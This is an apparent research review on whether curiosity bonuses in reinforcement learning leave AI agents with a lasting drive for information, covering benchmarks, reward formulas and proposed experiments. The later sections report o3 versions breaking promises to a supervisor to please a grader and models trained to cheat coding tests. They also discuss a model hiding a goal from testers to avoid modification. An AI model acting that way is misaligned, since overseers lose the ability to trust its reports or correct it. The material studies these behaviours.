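Better harnesses also helped weaker models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. With the standard harness, no leading model had got past the game's first level.

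Zeng and colleagues went further and built a procedure for experimenting into their harness. The model has to write the game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its parameters. They reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which overstates the harness's benefit a little but can't account for most of the gap.

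A drive produced by training would be in the model's parameters. The parameters did not change, so any such drive was also present when the model scored 13%. The improvement came from a better memory and a better method.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56% using an open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. It seeks information in a fairly scientific way, although it has no learned exploration policy and nothing in its design rewards information for its own sake.

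The best results count slightly against a strong drive to seek information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need much more exploration than people. An agent that wanted to know everything about a game would also use actions to try objects that had nothing to do with winning. GPT-6 Astra either has no strong desire of this kind or sets it aside to win.

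In a separate setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs to handle combat, track patrol movements and check its predictions against what it saw. In effect, it learned a world model by writing one in code. However, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, so they don't test whether an agent can distinguish chance outcomes from patterns it could still learn. They also don't test whether it can think of a question that the designers haven't already built an answer to. ARC Prize plans to aim its next test, due in early 2027, at tasks that require new ideas.

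### What people do with a reset button

An agent can win a game without understanding the parts that don't matter for winning. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates exploration from testing. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. An agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, without being scored, and can reset it at any time. The agent must then fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule has changed, or bring about a given arrangement of objects.

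Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of test. The size of the gap is less certain, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt.

The models also explored differently from people. Resetting and deliberately waiting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, while the models did so far less. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to find out what caused an effect, though Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that resets caused the better scores.

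The models' other weakness was in revising rules they had already worked out. Some recognised that a new observation contradicted a rule, but still used the rule afterwards. More computation didn't reliably help. In 18 of the 43 worlds, the average score did not rise steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive.

Current models would probably do better on AutumnBench, given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since. But 17 of the AutumnBench worlds involve chance, so success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee success on AutumnBench.

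The agents in AutumnBench knew what kind of test was coming, so they had a practical reason to learn even though their exploration was not scored. The benchmark is therefore not a test of curiosity. Both a curious agent and one that only wanted to pass would have used a free reset to find out more. The models' failure to do so is evidence that they were poor experimenters, but it does not show whether they were curious.

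### Rewarding unusual answers

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, often on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens more often once the model has settled on one approach to a problem.

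According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the variety in a model's answers comes mainly from random choices of tokens. Researchers have tried to add to it in many ways, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising. For an answer of *T* tokens, the bonus is the average surprise per token:

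*B* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log(probability the model gave each token)

The total reward is then

reward = *r* + *ω* × min( |*r*|/*κ*, *α* × *B* )

where *r* is the reward for correctness, *α* scales the bonus, *κ* sets a cap on it, and *ω* is a weight that shrinks during training. The cap matters because the most surprising thing a model can write is nonsense. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with *ω* = 1 and *κ* = 2, so that the bonus can't exceed 0.5.

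| Answer | Scaled bonus | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Random tokens | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Without the cap, the model would get the highest reward by writing gibberish. The cap lowers the reward for gibberish below that for any correct answer, but leaves it above that for a confident mistake.

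Dai and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2 with ordinary GRPO and 50.6 with the bonus. On the two harder benchmarks, both from the AIME competition, the gain was 2.5 points. An AIME exam has 15 questions, so this is less than half a question per exam. When the bonus kept its full weight throughout training, the average was 48.2, the same as with ordinary GRPO. The best schedule applied the bonus strongly at first and then removed it abruptly.

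Perhaps more importantly, the bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because confident mistakes received the largest penalty. Under ordinary training, this difference gradually disappeared.

Dai and colleagues also tried a measure closer to epistemic uncertainty. They trained several estimators, each on a different sample of the model's answers, to predict the reward an unfinished answer would earn, and gave the model a bonus where the estimators disagreed. The disagreement fell during training and was larger for unfamiliar kinds of question, as expected of epistemic uncertainty. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 estimators but hardly changed with two.

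### Paying for length and noise

A badly designed bonus can make a model wordy. If the bonus were the sum of the surprise over all tokens, an answer of 2,000 tokens would get twice as much as one of 1,000 that was equally surprising per token. Dai and colleagues avoid this by averaging the surprise over the tokens. *Count Counts* (2025) gives a related reason not to add up a bonus for each step. If an answer has *H* equally uncertain steps with independent errors, the uncertainty of the whole answer grows only with √*H*. If each of 100 steps has an uncertainty of 1, the whole answer has an uncertainty of 10, but adding up a bonus of 1 per step would give 100.

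Longer answers can also be useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped term for the model's uncertainty about the next token, and reports longer answers without more repetition. The researchers count this as a benefit because a model may need more steps for a hard problem. Length alone doesn't show whether a model is reasoning carefully or padding, so the test is whether the extra tokens lead to more correct answers.

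Language models can also earn rewards for noise they produce themselves, which is a version of the noisy-TV problem. The method in *Count Counts* ignores code the model writes when the model has no way to run it, because such code would look novel without helping. It also limits how often the model can earn the bonus, since a bonus available everywhere would lead to aimless exploration. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens can't dominate the reward.

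Counting how often the model has tried each approach works badly for a different reason. When Dai and colleagues grouped answers by their overall content, most fell into the same few groups, so the counts couldn't distinguish a new line of reasoning from an old one. Random network distillation has had mixed results. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), it did worse on programming problems than GRPO with no bonus, but *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses it for mathematics as an especially effective measure of novelty. The papers took their measurements from different layers of the network, which may explain some of the disagreement. The first used the last layer, and the second found that the middle layers gave a cleaner signal.

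These bonuses create a drive during training, because they push the model towards unusual answers whether or not the answers are right. But it's a stretch to call most of them epistemic, since they reward the model for writing text to which it assigned low probability, not for finding something out about the world. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to an epistemic drive. Its agent acts in an environment over many turns and is penalized for observations that give it no new information. Even there, a drive in training isn't evidence that the finished model values knowledge for its own sake.

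### Measuring curiosity from context

Learning progress has always been hard to use as a reward because the world model has to learn from an observation before anyone can measure how much the observation helped. Language models may offer a shortcut because they can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Researchers can measure how much an observation helps such a model by hiding the observation and seeing how much worse the predictions become.

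Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, worked out when this gives the right answer. They first train a sequence model to predict what happens in many environments that differ in some hidden way, using records of random actions. They then freeze it and train a separate policy to explore new environments of the same kind. For an observation *o*, the policy's reward is

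*r* = Σ over later observations of [ log *p*(later observation, with *o* in the context) − log *p*(later observation, with *o* hidden) ]

If the sequence model predicts exactly as Bayes' rule requires, the expected reward is

information gain + help with predicting the next observation − information that later observations would have provided anyway

The last term shrinks as the agent collects more data, but the middle term doesn't. Even an agent that already knows all the laws of motion can better predict where a ball will be a moment later if it sees where the ball is now.

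This lets an agent earn reward from a noisy television without learning anything about how the television works. Suppose the agent can switch the television to one of eight channels at random, and the channel then stays on until the next switch. Seeing which channel came up reduces the agent's uncertainty about the next picture by 3 bits, so it earns 3 bits each time it switches and then watches for a step. Elmoznino and colleagues prove more generally that no reward that uses a limited number of the sequence model's predictions can equal the information gain in every environment.

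The result is much better when each trial is independent of the last, as in many laboratory experiments. The middle term is then zero. On average, the information gain is at least as large as the new reward and at most as large as learning progress of the kind Schmidhuber proposed. The table shows how close their expected values are for the first flip of the earlier coin of unknown bias.

| Measure | Bits |
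|---|---|
| New reward, with 1 later flip | 0.08 |
| New reward, with 10 later flips | 0.22 |
| New reward, with 100 later flips | 0.27 |
| True information gain | 0.28 |
| Learning progress | 0.42 |

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards on three problems with independent trials. In the first, the agent had to map an unknown surface from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others. The second was the code-breaking game Mastermind, and the third was a game in which the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. In versions without noise, a policy that sought surprise did about as well as any. With noise, it did worse than choosing at random on all three problems. Policies that used the new reward or learning progress avoided this, and on the surface problem they matched a policy trained directly on how well its measurements predicted the rest of the surface.

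Language models do seek information when experiments are independent of one another, but only approximately in environments where one moment leads to the next, which include most games and nearly all of ordinary life. The models tested were also small and trained for the purpose. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the predictions of large general-purpose models often depart from Bayes' rule, which would distort the reward. A sequence model trained on random behaviour may also predict badly once the policy starts to choose its actions well.

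Of the systems in this section, this policy has the clearest epistemic drive, because its training rewards only the information it gathers. The sequence model has no such drive, since it only makes the predictions used to calculate the reward. The experiments don't address whether the policy represents knowledge as a goal.

### Curiosity as a trait of character

Companies also use the word "curiosity" for part of a model's personality. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, includes curiosity among the traits the company hopes the model will have. Character training rewards the model for giving responses that a curious person might give, or trains it to imitate them. Such responses include a good follow-up question or visible enthusiasm for an odd fact. Unlike an intrinsic reward for curiosity, this reward depends on how well the response fits the character, not on whether the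 model learned anything, so a model can seem curious without seeking information.

The trait might still lead to a drive. A model that has practised asking interested questions might start asking them when nobody benefits, or keep investigating after it has finished its task. Conversation is poor evidence either way, because follow-up questions usually help the model give a better answer. ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench can't show whether a model has the drive either, since almost anything an agent learns there might turn out to be useful.

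A better test would use the two boxes again and let a language model give up points for a peek after its choice is final, when the answer can't win it anything. The researchers would first have to establish that points influence the model's choices, for example by checking that it gives up points for a useful peek but declines one that would lose it more points than it could gain. They would also need to offer it something equally useless that carries no information, such as changing the colour of the box, in case it tends to accept any offer.

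If the model gave something up only when it got information in return, and gave up more when the odds were closer to even, it would be acting like the monkeys that gave up juice. Comparing the same model before and after character training would show whether the training had produced the effect. The researchers should also run the test within a long, ordinary task that doesn't mention curiosity, because a model that recognised the set-up might make the same choices just to stay in character.

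## How a curiosity reward changes an agent's goals

If a language model gave up points to see useless information, its designers would want to know which part of its training was responsible. Character training is one possible cause, but a curiosity bonus is a more direct one because it rewards the agent for gaining information. While the bonus applies, its effect on the agent's best course of action is easy to calculate.

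### When information outweighs the task

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives 1.0 points and no information, while option B gives 0.8 points and 0.5 bits of information. A is better on task reward alone. With a bonus of *β* points per bit, B's total reward is 0.8 + 0.5*β*, so B becomes the better choice when *β* is above 0.4.

How long the reversal lasts depends on what the bonus measures. Suppose *β* is 1 and each choice of B teaches the agent half as much as the one before. In a second version, B teaches the agent nothing, but each choice of it flips a biased coin that lands heads 11% of the time. Even an agent that knows the bias gets an average surprise of 0.5 bits per flip. The table gives the total value of B under each kind of bonus.

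| Choice of B | Bonus for information gain | Bonus for prediction error on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Second | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Third | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Hundredth | 0.80 | 1.30 |

A is always worth 1.00, so the agent rewarded for information gain picks B twice and A from then on, losing a total of 0.4 points of task reward. The agent rewarded for prediction error keeps picking B because of the noisy-TV problem, and loses 200 points over 1,000 choices.

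More generally, an agent that plans well gives up a point of task reward only if it expects at least a point of bonus in return. So for a bonus based on information gain,

task reward given up ≤ *β* × total information the agent expects to gain

If the agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and *β* is 1, it expects to sacrifice at most 10 points over its lifetime. A reward for prediction error has no such limit.

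These figures are for the best possible policy, which a learning agent may never find. The agent in the VizDoom maze never reached the vest without a curiosity bonus, so a bonus can be worth using even if it somewhat distorts the agent's goals.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A designer might hope for a bonus that helps the agent learn without changing what it is best for the agent to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards have this property in every environment. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds to each move from *s* to *s*′ the reward

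*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much a point one step later counts compared with a point now.

Suppose there is no discounting, and a hall has a potential of 2 and a storeroom a potential of 5. Walking into the storeroom adds 3 points and walking back out subtracts 3, so a round trip adds nothing. With discounting, the added rewards along any endless path sum to −Φ(starting state), provided the potentials are bounded. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

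An added reward can cause problems when the agent can return to an earlier state without losing the reward it gained by leaving. If a robot earns a point for each step towards its charger and loses nothing for stepping away, it can step back and forth forever, collecting points. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to added rewards that don't come from a potential. They also show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals along the way.

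The theorem's converse is that any other addition to the reward, except a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal. The designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. With a weight of 0.3, the agent still correctly prefers A to B. But if B's original reward were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the same weight would raise its total to 1.05, and the agent would wrongly prefer B.

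The theorem doesn't cover typical curiosity bonuses. An agent that enters an unfamiliar room gets a bonus and keeps it when it leaves. The bonus also depends on the agent's past. Random network distillation gives a large bonus for the first visit to a room and a small one for the hundredth, so no fixed potential for the room could produce both.

A designer could instead attach the potential to the agent's beliefs, treating them as part of the state, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. Let *H* be the entropy of those beliefs, which measures how much the agent has yet to learn, and set the potential to −*H*. The added reward for a step that changes the entropy from *H* to *H*′ is then

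*F* = *H* − *γH*′ = (*H* − *H*′) + (1 − *γ*)*H*′

The first bracketed term is the fall in uncertainty, which on average equals the information gain. The rest is a small reward, at every step, for the agent's remaining uncertainty.

Suppose the agent can settle one yes-or-no question, worth 1 bit, and *γ* is 0.9. If it settles the question immediately, it receives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. If it never settles it, it receives 0.1 at every step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. The agent therefore gains nothing from the bonus by learning the answer. A curiosity bonus that satisfies the theorem doesn't change how a perfect planner behaves, so it gives that agent no epistemic drive.

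A potential-based curiosity reward could still help an agent that is learning by trial and error. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't get them but uses the potential to set its initial estimates of its actions' values. A designer could therefore get the same effect by giving the agent high initial estimates for certain states and letting experience correct them. The goal-seeking robot arm that learned without a curiosity bonus explored for a similar reason, because it favored whatever it hadn't yet ruled out.

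### What is left when the bonus goes

Most designers use a bonus that changes the best policy, then reduce its weight, *β*, to zero, as Byrnes proposes for AGI. But setting *β* to zero changes only the reward in later training, so if training stops at the same moment, the agent goes on acting as before.

If training continues, the agent may stop exploring where exploration isn't useful. It would still gather useful information, as any competent agent would.

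A habit can outlast the bonus for a while. The agent that learned to value B at 1.3 points because of the coin receives only 0.8 from B once the bonus is gone. If each choice moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it receives, the estimate falls below A's 1.0 after nine choices, and the agent switches to A. However, this correction happens only where the agent gets new experience. A similar habit tied to a situation that never came up again in training would remain unchanged.

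The third possibility is that the agent has come to value knowledge as a terminal goal. It would then look for information in ways that training never rewarded, such as building an instrument, and it might try to prevent training that would make it care less about knowledge. An agent that explores only out of habit would have no reason to do either.

The HyperX experiments and those of Dai and colleagues withdrew a curiosity bonus but measured task success. Keller and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with a new one before practice began, so no habit from the old policy could carry over. None of these experiments measured how much task reward an agent would still give up for information it couldn't use.

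### Why a reward need not become a goal

An agent trained with a reward for information may not end up wanting information, because training only strengthens whatever produced rewarded actions. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe training as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions. How much influence a pattern ends up with also depends on how likely the network was to have it to begin with.

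*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example credited to Alex Turner. A robot might have a pattern that makes it grab whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. A reward for collecting trash would strengthen this pattern, although the pattern contains no concept of reward, or even of a clean room.

An agent rewarded for information gain in a building full of closed doors could learn any of several goals: to open doors, to approach unfamiliar things, to increase its reward, or to find things out. All four would produce much the same behaviour in the building, but in a library with no doors, only some of them would lead the agent to pick up a book.

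Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which is consistent with an agent learning to dislike either lying or getting caught. Any history of rewards is also consistent with the agent learning to like the reward signal itself.

He adds that an agent can attach value only to concepts it already has, and that at the start of training it has none. This matters especially for curiosity, because designers use curiosity bonuses mostly in early training. An agent that hasn't yet formed a concept of knowledge can't acquire knowledge as a goal. It could instead come to value doors or bright colours, and continue to value them later.

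Because a curiosity bonus fades as things become familiar, opening the same door soon stops being rewarded, while looking for unopened doors is rewarded for as long as any remain. This favours more general patterns of behaviour over narrow ones, though it doesn't determine how general they will be.

### Models that aim at the grader

The best evidence on how reinforcement learning changes a model's goals concerns the pursuit of reward, not curiosity. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They examined how much each version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores answers in training.

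A model trained to serve its grader acts the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader and users prefer the same thing. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs about these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy uses the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

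The researchers had first tried teaching the models a preference held by only one party, but the models tended to assume that others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise a test and choose what it thought the testers wanted.

In one experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

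| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during the run, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, changed comparatively little. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests followed the grader's preferences more than the original models did. For one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points.

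The evidence comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo may be different, or the invented documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

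The finding about o3 is relevant to curiosity because it supports the general claim that reinforcement learning can gradually change what a model's choices depend on, without anyone intending it. It doesn't suggest that a model rewarded for information would come to value knowledge. A model that aims at reward would seek information only as long as it believed information was rewarded, and it might stop exploring at once if it learned that the bonus was gone. In models that understand their own training, reward-seeking is therefore an alternative to terminal curiosity, and evidence that reward-seeking is common is slight evidence against terminal curiosity.

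### What spreads in training, and how far

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures of training quantitatively so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

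Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes with a curiosity bonus. A preference for unfamiliar things can earn reward in every kind of building, but a preference for red doors can earn it in only one. If the agent trains only in that kind of building, both preferences can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes. If it divides its episodes equally among 100 kinds of building, the preference for red doors can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while the preference for unfamiliar things can still earn it in all 10,000.

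Varied training with a curiosity bonus should therefore make a broad drive to explore more likely. But it should favour reward-seeking just as much, because aiming at the reward also works in every building.

By the same reasoning, once the bonus is gone, training should gradually remove exploration that lowers task reward, but not exploration that leaves it unchanged. An agent that spent its later training where exploring did not lower task reward could therefore keep its drive intact, and its designers would see no drop in its scores. Van der Weij and colleagues did not test this prediction about curiosity.

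A trained trait may also not carry over beyond the settings where the model learned it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The comparison is loose, because character training works differently from a curiosity bonus. If it holds, a curiosity drive learned in games might never appear in a laboratory. Designers who trained the drive away in games might also leave it in place in the laboratory, where they hadn't checked for it.

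### Measuring the drive that remains

To find out whether a drive used in training stays on as a goal, researchers could train small agents in many simulated worlds and measure the weight each agent puts on information once the bonus is gone. They would need at least five groups:

1. Agents that keep the bonus throughout.
2. Agents that lose the bonus at the moment training ends.
3. Agents that lose it and then train further in worlds where useless information costs points.
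4. Agents that lose it and then train further in worlds that offer no useless information.
5. Agents that never have the bonus but learn from recordings of what the curious agents saw and did.

The fifth group separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of the richer experience the bonus produces. If the argument about free exploration is right, the fourth group should keep more of the drive than the third.

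The test would use options A and B again, with learning switched off so that the agents couldn't adapt. The researchers would make sure the information had no possible use, for example by ending the episode straight afterwards and carrying nothing over. They would then vary how many points an agent had to give up to get the information. An agent that gives up 0.2 points for 0.5 bits but refuses to give up 0.3 puts a weight of between 0.4 and 0.6 points on each bit. If that matches the *β* from its training, the agent has kept the whole drive. The most it will give up should rise with the number of bits, as it did for the monkeys that gave up juice, and should fall to zero for a coin whose bias the agent knows.

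A positive weight could still come from a habit, so the researchers could disable the familiar way of getting information and offer a new one that takes several unrewarded steps, such as assembling a sensor. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method they used on o3 could measure other dispositions, and the researchers could also adapt it for this test when the agent is a language model. One copy of the model would learn from invented documents that its grader rewards thorough investigation while its users want quick answers, and another copy would learn the opposite.

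| What remains of the drive | Gives up points for useless information | Assembles the sensor to get it | Effect of believing that the grader dislikes investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | None |
| A habit | Yes, by familiar actions | No | Little or none |
| A desire for reward | If it believes information is rewarded | If it believes information is rewarded | Stops seeking useless information |
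| Knowledge as a terminal goal | Yes | Yes | Keeps seeking it, unless it has a reason to hide this |

The exception in the last row is the hardest part of the test. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. A model that valued knowledge might turn down useless information during the test so that its designers would not change its curiosity. Its written reasoning might not reveal this. Lindsey reports that one recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

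The researchers could teach another copy of the model that its training is over and nobody will ever modify it again. A model whose only goal was reward would have no new reason to seek useless information. If this copy began giving up points to get such information, the most likely explanation would be that knowledge had been one of the model's goals all along and the model had been hiding that goal. Small agents with no information about their own training couldn't do this, so they are the better place to start.
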